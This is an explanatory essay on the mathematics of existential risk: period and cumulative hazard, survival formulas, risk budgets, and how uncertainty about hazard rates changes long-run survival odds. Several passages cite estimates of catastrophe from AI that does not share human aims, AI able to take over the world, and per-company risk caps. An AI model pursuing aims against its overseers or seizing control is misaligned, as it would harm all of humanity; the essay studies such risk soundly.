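# Can the risk of civilizational catastrophe be driven near zero and kept there?

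## Hazard rates, survival and existential security

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Much of the research concerns particular dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A more general question is whether the total risk from all sources can fall low enough, and stay low for long enough, that humanity will probably survive for millions of years.

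Even a small risk of catastrophe per century can add up to a large one over time. If the risk is 0.1% per century, humanity has a 99.9% chance of getting through any one century. But a million years contain 10,000 centuries, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005% (1 in 22,000). If the risk is one in a million per century, the chance of lasting the million years is 99%. Both risks are small by everyday standards, and a few centuries of experience would not be enough to tell them apart.

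### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) begins with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit judged the second many times worse, because it also ends everything that might have come later. The first war would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, because the loss of potential would not be permanent.

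Period risk is the probability that a catastrophe occurs during a given period, assuming humanity has survived to the start of it. Periods here are centuries unless stated otherwise. A period risk of 1% for the thirtieth century is compatible with almost any view about whether humanity will survive until then.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment, given survival so far. A steady hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 per year produces a period risk of about 0.1% per century. The hazard rate can also vary within a century. For example, the danger of nuclear war was presumably far higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than a year later.

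Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe occurs at some point during a span of time. If period risk stays at 1% per century for 100 centuries, the cumulative risk is about 63%.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to found the field, drew a further distinction between state risks and transition risks (also called step risks). A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of an asteroid strike. Without any means of deflection, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. Humanity faces a transition risk once, when it passes from one condition to another, and the risk does not generally grow with the time the transition takes. The usual example is the creation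 of AI systems more capable than people. There is therefore a standing reason to get out of a state risk quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a transition.

Some dangers involve both a transition and a continuing risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it left arsenals that pose a risk every year they exist. Whether advanced AI would follow the same pattern is one of the main points in dispute.

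Uncertainty about the level of risk also doesn't compound over time the way the risk itself does. Suppose there is an even chance that civilization is already permanently safe and an even chance that it faces a 1% risk every century forever. The risk for the coming century is then 0.5%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about one half, because whichever case is true holds in every century. Compounding the 0.5% would wrongly make survival look practically impossible.

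### Existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". His 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* compares it to firefighting: humanity would have put out the current fires and also set up the mechanisms that keep fire from becoming a serious threat again. For Ord, the total risk over the whole future has to be small. He treats that total as a budget that all generations have to share and none can replenish. He does not ask for zero risk, which he thinks is impossible to reach and possibly harmful to pursue.

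One of two ways to stay within such a budget is for period risk to keep falling. In Ord's example, the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving all future centuries is then slightly above 90%. If the risk stayed at 1% instead, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries, around 5% of the time it has already existed. An occasional bad century does no great harm if the downward trend holds, but the decline has to be fast enough, because catastrophe is still nearly certain if the risk falls very slowly.

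The other way is for risk to become extremely low and then hold steady. Ord focuses mostly on continued decline, but a constant risk can also be low enough if the future is finite. A constant risk of 1 in 100,000 per century gives about a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Lasting a trillion years requires a much lower risk. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per *year* would add up to about 1% over that span.

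Ord gives two reasons why the risk might decline. Some work, such as building institutions that watch for new dangers, lowers risk in many centuries at once, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may eventually run out. These are reasons to think a decline is possible, but they don't establish that it is likely, and some of Ord's own later observations count against it. He had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, but he found that unity during the Covid pandemic lasted only a few months before opinion split along familiar national and political lines. He also found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two. Covid was never an existential threat, so it is weak evidence about how humanity would handle one, though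 there is little other evidence.

### The time of perils

The idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", is older than current estimates of the risk. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined a sequence that might occur on many worlds, in which life evolves, intelligence emerges, and science gives intelligent beings the power to save and take lives on a vast scale. Some civilizations set limits and "safely pass through" this period, while others perish. Sagan thought the underlying problem was that humanity had become powerful without becoming correspondingly wise.

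Parfit claimed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present the hinge of history. He thought that if people acted wisely, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, points out that Parfit asserted this without argument in his written work. Parfit gave his only argument in a 2015 talk, where he said that many threats, such as large asteroids, would be less serious once people lived on more than one planet.

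The time of perils hypothesis, as the term is now used, is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives that long. MacAskill explains why the argument for giving priority to present risks depends on both parts of this claim. If risk stays high, humanity probably has no very long future to protect. A later century may also matter more than this one if risk will be even higher then.

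Ord calls Sagan's time of perils the "precipice". He dates its start to the first atomic explosion, in 1945. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he holds that humanity then became a greater threat to itself than nature was. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six. Writers often quote this figure as covering the period to 2100, but Ord's estimates for the separate dangers cover the 100 years from the time of writing, so the end date is nearer 2120.

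Other well-known estimates concern different outcomes. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization even odds of lasting to 2100. Thorstad correctly reports this as a 50% chance of civilizational collapse, which humanity might well survive. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, presents the same forecast as the odds of human survival. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. That is close to Ord's number, but his covers a broader category than extinction.

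These are estimates, not measurements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* collects Ord's caveats that readers should not take his numbers as precise or completely objective, and that he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. The largest components are below, with the direction in which he thought each had moved by February 2024, along with two smaller ones that attract a lot of public concern.

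| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Direction by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics, mainly engineered ones | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Ord puts the combined risk from all natural dangers at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. AI is the largest risk in his estimate. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he saw about a 50% chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they did, about a 20% chance of their losing control of the future. Multiplying the two gives his 10% figure for AI.

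So more than half of the one in six comes from something that looks like a transition risk. If the one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving four centuries and about a 16% chance of surviving ten. If most of it comes from a single transition, later centuries could be much safer, or they could bring further transitions of the same kind. We can't tell which from the estimate alone. Ord expects the precipice to last only a handful of centuries, because a risk that high must either come down or end in disaster. That is a good argument that the period will be short, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will survive it.

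Ord does not appear to have replaced his estimate of one in six. In his 2024 talk he said of the separate estimates that "none of them have moved that far", and he offered no new numbers. He considered climate risk lower for two reasons. Emissions were on a lower path than the worst scenarios assume, which reduced the danger, and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the danger had been smaller all along. He considered nuclear risk higher after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major US–Russian arms treaty close to expiry and a large share of private funding for arms-control work gone.

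His later remarks are mostly about AI. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world and favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. These remarks are more about when the danger might come and what to do about it than about its overall size.

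### Three views of how the danger ends

Most people who write about the time of perils agree that risk is too high now, but they disagree about what could lower it and how far.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall enough. He observes that people who think current risk is high usually blame new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He finds the usual reasons for expecting a steep and lasting drop too weak. But he sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many separate questions for one paper.

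On a second view, risk declines gradually as societies grow richer and more capable. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) starts from the observation that halting development is not safe once any risky technology exists. Further development can then lower risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people wealthier, and so more willing to pay for safety. This greater willingness to pay could produce a Kuznets curve, in which a harm first rises with wealth and later falls. On this account, safety comes from many good enough decisions about how much to spend on it, and there need be no single turning point.

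The third view is that a single transition, most likely the arrival of advanced AI, could determine whether catastrophic risk stays near zero. MacAskill treats this as a separate worldview from the time of perils and associates it with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, whoever holds power when the technology arrives, human or machine, may be able to fix their values in place indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make very long-lasting institutions technically feasible. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the hopeful version, in which AI that shares human aims takes civilization beyond Earth and makes it robust against later threats. Permanence alone would not achieve this, because a lasting order could be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe itself.

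The second and third views can overlap. Shulman, in a 2022 comment reproduced on the EA Forum, thought it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe would approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survived. Some of his reasons involve gradual change, such as growing wealth that protects people against natural disasters and cheap, widespread detection of biological threats. Others depend on AI, such as friendly systems that block hostile ones and automated enforcement that could keep a treaty against weapons of mass destruction in place for billions of years.

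## How a small risk per century adds up over a million years

A short calculation shows how far and how fast risk would have to fall for humanity to have a long future.

Call the period risks of successive centuries r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r₁. A civilization that reaches the second century has a chance of 1 − r₂ of getting through that one too, so its chance of getting through both is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). After n centuries the chance of survival is

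S(n) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

This does not assume that the centuries are independent of one another. Because r₂ applies only to a civilization that survived the first century, it can reflect whatever the survivors would have learned or built. If the risk is the same in every century, the formula becomes (1 − r)ⁿ, which gives these chances of survival:

| Risk per century | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
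|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹ | 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹¹⁰⁰ |
| 1% | 90.4% | 1 in 4 × 10⁴³ | 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁴⁸ |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴⁵ |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 90.5% | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |

A risk of 1% per century over a million years and a risk of 0.001% per century over a billion years leave nearly the same tiny chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the risk per century is small, that chance depends almost entirely on the risk multiplied by the number of centuries, which is 100 in both cases. The most extreme numbers are not believable as forecasts, because nobody could be sure enough that the risk would stay constant.

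Centuries are only a convenient unit. For a hazard rate h that varies from moment to moment, the chance of surviving a very short interval is about 1 minus h times the length of the interval. As *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on modelling the risk of falls, explains, multiplying these chances over all the intervals up to time t gives

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Here exp(−H) means e (about 2.718) to the power of −H, and H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed over time up to t. The product turns into a sum because the logarithm of 1 − x is very close to −x when x is small. Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The chance of survival is 90% when H is 0.1, 37% when H is 1, and 1 in 22,000 when H is 10.

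*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the formula to a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, an 11% chance of catastrophe. A company that stayed at the cap for 30 months, the longest development period that Gan's main scenario allows, would run a 26% risk.

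A transition risk multiplies the chance of survival by a single factor, which is 0.9 for a transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the date of the transition doesn't affect the chance of surviving into the far future, as long as neither the transition risk nor the later hazard depends on that date.

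A one-time risk can be well worth taking if it lowers the risk that continues afterwards. Suppose a civilization faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century indefinitely, and a transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe would reduce this to one in a million per century. The transition would raise its chance of lasting a million years from 1 in 22,000 to about 89%, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the transition itself.

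### The risk budget

The same formula also gives the risk that a survival target allows. A 90% chance of survival requires a cumulative hazard of no more than 0.105, whatever the length of time. Spread evenly, that allows a risk per century of about 1 in 100,000 over a million years, or about 1 in 100 million over a billion years.

The allowable risk per century depends much more on how long civilization is meant to last than on how confident we want to be that it will. A 50% chance of lasting a million years allows a risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century. Raising that chance to 90% cuts the allowable risk by a factor of less than seven, while extending the period to a billion years cuts it by a factor of a thousand.

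Even a tiny chance of lasting a billion years requires a low risk per century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) puts the constant risk that would leave a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long at about 1.6 in a million per century. The exact figure is 1.8 in a million, which does not affect his point that the risk would have to be around 100,000 times lower than many current estimates. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about 175 times lower still.

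The risk does not have to be the same in every century. If Ord's estimate of a one in six risk for the coming century is right, that century adds 0.18 to the cumulative hazard, more than the total allowed for a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Even with no risk afterward, the chance would be 83%. The target for later centuries hardly changes. A 75% chance of lasting a million years from now would still require an average risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century after this one.

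### When survival forever is possible

In *Survival Strategies*, the mathematician David Eubanks (2008) asks what it would take for a species, a civilization or a computer file to last forever. He calls a sequence of yearly survival odds "survivable" if the chance of lasting forever is greater than zero. As long as each year's risk is below 100%, that chance is positive if the yearly risks add up to a finite number, and zero if they don't.

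Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any x, 1 − x is at most exp(−x). Multiplying this inequality across the first n centuries gives an upper bound of exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)) on the chance of surviving them. As n increases, the sum grows without limit, so the bound and the chance of survival both fall to zero.

Now suppose the sum is finite. From some century onwards, the remaining risks must add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of those centuries can't be greater than the sum of their risks, so a civilization that gets that far has a better than even chance of surviving all the rest. Its chance of getting that far is also positive, because it is the product of a finite number of positive factors. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive chance of surviving forever. Each risk must be below one because a single century of certain catastrophe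 would make the whole product zero, even if the sum is finite.

The same result holds for a continuous hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only if the area under the hazard curve, called the cumulative hazard, is finite. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that when this area is finite, some fraction of cases never fail, which statisticians who study lifespans call the "cure fraction".

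Three patterns of falling risk show what the condition means in practice.

If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the risks add up to 20% and the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first five centuries, which lower the chance of survival to 81.8%. All later centuries together lower it by only another half a percentage point.

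According to Eubanks, if each period's hazard is a fixed fraction b of the one before, surviving forever is as hard as surviving 1/(1 − b) periods at the starting hazard. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, that is equivalent to two centuries at 10%, which gives about an 81% chance of surviving forever. If it instead falls by only a hundredth of its value each century, the equivalent is roughly a hundred centuries at 10%. The chance of surviving forever is then about 1 in 29,000, even though the sequence meets the condition.

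If the risk falls as 1/t², where t is the number of the century, the count has to start at 2, because the formula gives a risk of 100% when t is 1. The risks are then 25%, 11%, 6.25%, 4% and so on. The chance of surviving each century is 1 − 1/t², which equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t². When these chances are multiplied together, nearly all the factors cancel, and the chance of surviving forever is one half. If the risk is a tenth as high (0.1/t²), the count can start at 1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 84%.

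In the final case, the risk falls as 0.1/t. It is 10%, 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% in the first four centuries, which looks much like the other declines. But the sum of 1/t has no limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. It may take an extremely long time, because the sum grows only logarithmically. The chance of surviving is 74% after a thousand years, 37% after a million and about 19% after a billion, halving each time the period becomes roughly a thousand times longer.

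More generally, *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) notes that if risk falls as 1 over t to the power α, the cumulative hazard over all time is finite only when α is greater than 1, meaning that risk falls faster than 1/t. A civilization's risk could fall faster or slower than that. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology multiplies the danger by (1 + t)ᵏ, while safeguards divide it by (1 + t)² regardless of k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If k is 1.5, risk still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

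### Finite futures and constant floors

Whether the infinite sum converges can matter little over any finite length of time. Suppose risk falls as 0.1 over t to the power 1.01, slightly faster than 0.1/t. The chance of surviving forever is then about 1 in 24,000 rather than zero, but the chance of surviving a billion years is 21%, compared with 19% under 0.1/t. A civilization could not tell from its own history which of the two patterns its risk followed, and it would have little reason to care.

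Any civilization's future probably has an end, so "permanently" low risk only has to last until then. Thorstad discusses a scenario from Bostrom in which people remain on Earth for a billion years, until it becomes less habitable, and a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that runs for 100 trillion years. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that the universe may eventually be unable to support life, or even stored information, because matter may be unstable.

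A finite horizon makes the requirement for low risk less strict than it sounds. A constant risk of 1 in a billion per century would make catastrophe certain in an endless future, but it leaves a 99% chance of lasting a billion years. Even so, a 90% chance of lasting 100 trillion years would require an average risk of about 1 in 10 trillion per century.

A floor is a level below which the risk never falls. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet that could strike in any year and destroy every copy of whatever is trying to survive. If the yearly chance of such total destruction stays constant, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, even if all other risks disappear.

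A constant floor on risk also limits a civilization's expected lifetime. Suppose the only remaining risk is f per century. The expected number of centuries before catastrophe, counting the one in which it happens, is the sum of the chances of reaching each century: 1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + …, which equals 1/f. A floor of 1 in 100,000 per century therefore gives an expected lifetime of 100,000 centuries, or ten million years, and any additional risk shortens it.

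A civilization facing a constant risk of catastrophe is more likely than not to end before its expected lifetime. *Exponential*, a page in the reliability handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the median lifetime under a constant failure rate as about 0.69 times the mean. A civilization with an expected lifetime of ten million years therefore has an even chance of ending within 6.9 million years, and only a 37% chance of reaching ten million. To have a 90% chance of reaching a given age, a civilization needs an expected lifetime about ten times that age.

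If the risk stays at a constant floor, a long record of survival doesn't improve a civilization's outlook. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century, a civilization that has already lasted five million years can still expect to last another ten million, the same as at the beginning. Only lowering the floor would extend that. Natural hazards are an obvious candidate for such a floor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year on the risk from them, though people might learn to prevent some of these hazards.

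### How separate risks add

The total risk in the survival formula comes from many sources. If the sources are independent and any one of them is enough to end civilization, the chance of surviving them all is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each. The hazards are in the exponent, so multiplying the chances adds the hazards. Engineers use the same rule for a machine that can break in several ways. NIST's handbook calls this the competing risk model and says it holds whether the individual failure rates rise, fall or stay constant.

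Suppose a civilization faces three dangers, with constant risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per century. Removing the largest first, and then the second largest, has these effects:

| Dangers that remain | Total risk per century | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1% and 0.1% | 11.0% | 910 years |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1.1% | 9,100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100,000 years |

Removing the largest danger makes the expected lifetime ten times as long, but the next largest then limits it. Removing only the smallest danger instead would add about seven years. In general, according to Auburn University course notes on reliability, the expected lifetime under constant hazards is one divided by their sum. Because that sum is at least as large as the largest hazard, the expected lifetime can't exceed one divided by the largest hazard.

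Thorstad likewise splits the total risk into a biological part, b, and everything else, n. Eliminating biological risk would still leave n in every future century, which limits the long-run benefit of work on any single danger. In the example above, a civilization that had removed 99% of its original risk would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

Many small risks can also add up to more than the budget allows. A single danger of one in a million per century leaves a 99% chance of surviving a million years, but a hundred independent dangers of that size leave a 37% chance. The cap of 1% a month in Gan's paper has the same problem, because it applies to each company separately. If three companies stayed at the cap for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 30%.

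Real dangers are often linked, so removing one can reduce the total risk by more or less than that danger's own share. Preventing a nuclear war might also prevent a pandemic that would have followed the collapse of public health. A technology that ended one threat might make another worse. But a civilization still has to bring the combined risk from every source, including sources that don't exist yet, down to 1 in 100,000 per century to meet that limit.

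## What follows when the hazard rate itself is uncertain

Most of the calculations so far treat each century's risk as a known number, but nobody knows it, and estimates differ widely. Averaging the estimates and compounding the average gives the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of a civilization that may already be permanently safe. The error arises even if no possible world is perfectly safe, and it becomes enormous over long periods.

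Suppose someone has 90% credence (degree of belief) that the risk is 10% per century and 10% credence that it is one in 100 million. If the risk is 10%, civilization will almost certainly not last a million years. If it is one in 100 million, civilization has a 99.99% chance of lasting that long. The overall chance is therefore 10% of 99.99%, or very nearly 10%. Averaging the two risks first would give a constant risk of about 9% per century and only about a 1 in 10⁴¹⁰ chance of lasting a million years. That figure is far too low because this person thinks the risk is either 10% or one in 100 million, not 9%.

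For two possible risks, a and b, with credences p and 1 − p, the chance of surviving n centuries is

S(n) = p(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − p)(1 − b)ⁿ.

The right method is to compound each possible risk separately and then average the results. Compounding the average risk understates the chance of survival over any period longer than one century. The graph of (1 − r)ⁿ against r curves upwards, so a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve.

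The error of averaging the possible hazard rates, instead of the survival chances they imply, hardly matters over short periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, discusses the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change that put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely, the chance of surviving a century is about 95% by either method. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18% when the survival chances are correctly averaged, but 0.4% when the rates are averaged instead. Over a million years both methods give practically zero, because even a 0.01% annual risk is far too high for a span that long.

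So uncertainty helps only if we give some credence to rates low enough for the period in question. Even then, uncertainty alone can't make survival likely. In the first example, the chance of lasting a million years is almost exactly our credence in the low risk, so a 90% chance of survival would require slightly more than 90% credence in the low risk.

### The declining effective hazard

The credences should change as civilization survives. Each century of survival multiplies the odds in favour of the high-risk world by 0.9, because a civilization there has a 90% chance of surviving a century, while one in the low-risk world is almost certain to survive. The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall below 1 to 1 after 21 centuries. The effective hazard is the average of the possible risks, weighted by these updated credences.

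| Centuries survived | Chance of getting this far | Credence in the high-risk world | Effective risk for the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 41% | 76% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 21% | 52% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 0.44% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0.02% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 200 | 10.0% | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 94 million |

Compounding these falling risks over a million years gives the same answer as before, nearly 10%. Using a 9% risk for the coming century is reasonable, but using it for later centuries is a mistake, because anyone alive then would have reason to use a lower figure.

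Economists know this result from the study of interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value projects, such as limiting climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries. At a constant interest rate r, a dollar received t years from now is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, which is also the formula for the chance of surviving t years at a hazard rate of r. Weitzman showed that when the rate is uncertain, one should average these discount factors rather than the rates. The factors for high rates shrink fastest over time and contribute less and less to the average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

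Weitzman also showed that if each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates under the current weights. In the example above, the effective risk falls by only about 0.1 percentage points in the first century. It falls fastest around the 21st century of the example, by about 0.26 points per century, when the two worlds are roughly equally likely.

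Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer consider whether the United States should do the same. The economics has been more controversial than the mathematics. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging a project's future values, instead of its present values, gives a discount rate that rises towards its maximum. This ambiguity doesn't affect survival, because the chance of surviving is a probability, and the rules of probability require averaging it across the possible worlds.

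But the uncertainty has to persist. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) finds that uncertain interest rates justify a lower rate for the distant future when they are highly correlated over time. The same applies to catastrophe risk. If every century independently had a 90% chance of being dangerous and a 10% chance of being safe, we would learn nothing about the next century from surviving this one, so the risk in each would be 9% and compounding it would be correct.

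Some uncertainty about existential risk is clearly persistent. For example, superintelligent AI may turn out to be impossible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the economist Talbot Page's remark that with such a hypothesis "there is only one 'trial.'" Other uncertainty is about conditions that change over time. Relations between great powers can change within a decade, and one peaceful century does not guarantee another.

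A low hazard might also last a long time but not forever. Weitzman considers the same possibility for interest rates, and says his result would then hold for far-distant centuries but fail for still more distant millennia. In the two-world example, suppose the low-risk world has a 1 in 100,000 chance each century of turning permanently into the high-risk one. The chance that civilization lasts a million years falls only from 10% to 9%, but the chance that it lasts a billion years falls from 9% to practically zero.

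### Updating on survival

The true rate could of course take many values, not just two. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out a case with a continuous range of possible hazards. He wanted to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards in the way they do, given that a reward might be lost while they wait for it. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the result. If credence in a constant hazard rate λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving for a time t is

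S(t) = ∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. The effective hazard is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and eventually falls in proportion to 1/t.

If the hazard rate is uncertain, with a mean of 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is 1 in 101. If the rate were known to be exactly 1%, the chance would be about 1 in 3 × 10⁴³. Even under uncertainty, the chance of surviving forever is zero, as it is for any hazard that falls only in inverse proportion to time.

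A simpler starting point is to treat every risk per period, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The chance of surviving n periods is then the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all values of r:

∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1).

This gives a one-in-two chance of surviving the first period and a one-in-three chance of surviving the first two. For civilizations that reach them, the risk is therefore one in three in the second period and one in four in the third. In general, a civilization that has survived N periods has a chance of (N + 1)/(N + m + 1) of surviving m more.

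If the periods become very short, N and m both become very large and the ones stop mattering. The chance that something that has lasted T years will last another t years is then

T/(T + t).

A 100-year-old institution would have an even chance of lasting another 100 years and a 1 in 10 chance of lasting another 900. Setting k to 1/T in Sozou's formula gives the same rule. It is closely related to Lindy's law, the observation that the older some things are, the longer they can be expected to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law. Under the T/(T + t) rule, the median remaining life equals the present age, but the mean is infinite because the small chance of an extremely long life dominates the average.

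These formulas depend heavily on their starting assumptions, even though they look neutral. A uniform prior on the risk per century gives a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the first century, while a uniform prior on the risk per year gives a 1 in 101 chance. The choice of period matters much less after a long record of survival, which is why the period does not appear in the T/(T + t) rule.

The estimated chance of survival also depends on how many threats are counted. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers N independent threats and uses a uniform prior for the share of civilizations that survive each one. Without other evidence, the chance of surviving all of them is 1 in 2ᴺ, which is 1 in 2 for one threat and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Counting one threat as two would halve the estimated chance of survival, even though nothing about the world had changed.

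For very long futures, the estimated chance of survival depends mostly on the prior credence given to extremely low rates. A record of surviving 100 centuries barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century from a risk of 1 in 100 million, because survival was at least 99% likely under both. Over the next million years, the chance of survival would be 37% at the higher rate and 99.99% at the lower.

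### A lower estimate without a lower risk

In all these examples, the effective hazard falls while the true hazard stays the same. Demographers know this effect. If some people have a high constant death rate and others a low one, the high-risk people tend to die first, and the death rate among those who remain falls even though nobody has become healthier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) calls this a classical point and cites 1979 work by Vaupel and colleagues.

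A civilization in the high-risk world that has survived 50 centuries still faces a 10% risk in the next one. It has been very lucky, and its record gives it good reason to believe, wrongly, that it is safe. By contrast, the time of perils hypothesis claims that the hazard itself will fall.

How much people gain by removing this century's risk depends on whether the civilizations they save would be safe afterward. In the two-world example, removing all of this century's risk would raise the chance of lasting a million years by only about one in a billion, because civilization in the high-risk world would still almost certainly end later and the low-risk world had hardly any risk to remove. But if the true risk were 9% this century and one in 100 million in every later century, removing this century's risk would raise the chance by about nine percentage points. The gains differ this much even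 though both cases have a 9% risk this century and at least a 10% chance of a very long future.

### How much credence a low rate needs

Shulman used uncertainty about the hazard rate to criticise an argument that reducing existential risk becomes more valuable as the risk gets lower. The argument assumed a constant risk of 50% per century, which gives an expected future of two centuries, and showed that halving the risk doubles that future. Shulman objected that a constant 50% risk implies a chance of around 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of surviving a million years, an ordinary lifespan for a mammal species, and that even a constant 25% implies about 10⁻¹²⁵⁰. He thought it absurd to be that sure of anything about the distant future, and traced the problem to treating a constant hazard rate as certain. The argument's author replied that the constant rate was only an example.

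The comparison with mammals doesn't show that humanity's risk is low, since no other mammal has built nuclear weapons. But Shulman's objection still works as long as a low-risk future deserves some reasonable amount of credence, and Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether it does. As an alternative, Shulman suggested a one in six risk this century and another one in six over all later history. That would give humanity about a 69% chance of surviving as long as is physically possible.

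Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how low the long-run rate has to be for work on existential risk to be worthwhile. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk. He deliberately makes a pessimistic assumption about the second option, that it raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. The benefit lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant, such as another catastrophe or the appearance of a new intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place anyway. He assumes that such events occur at a constant rate r, so he multiplies the value at each later time t by exp(−rt).

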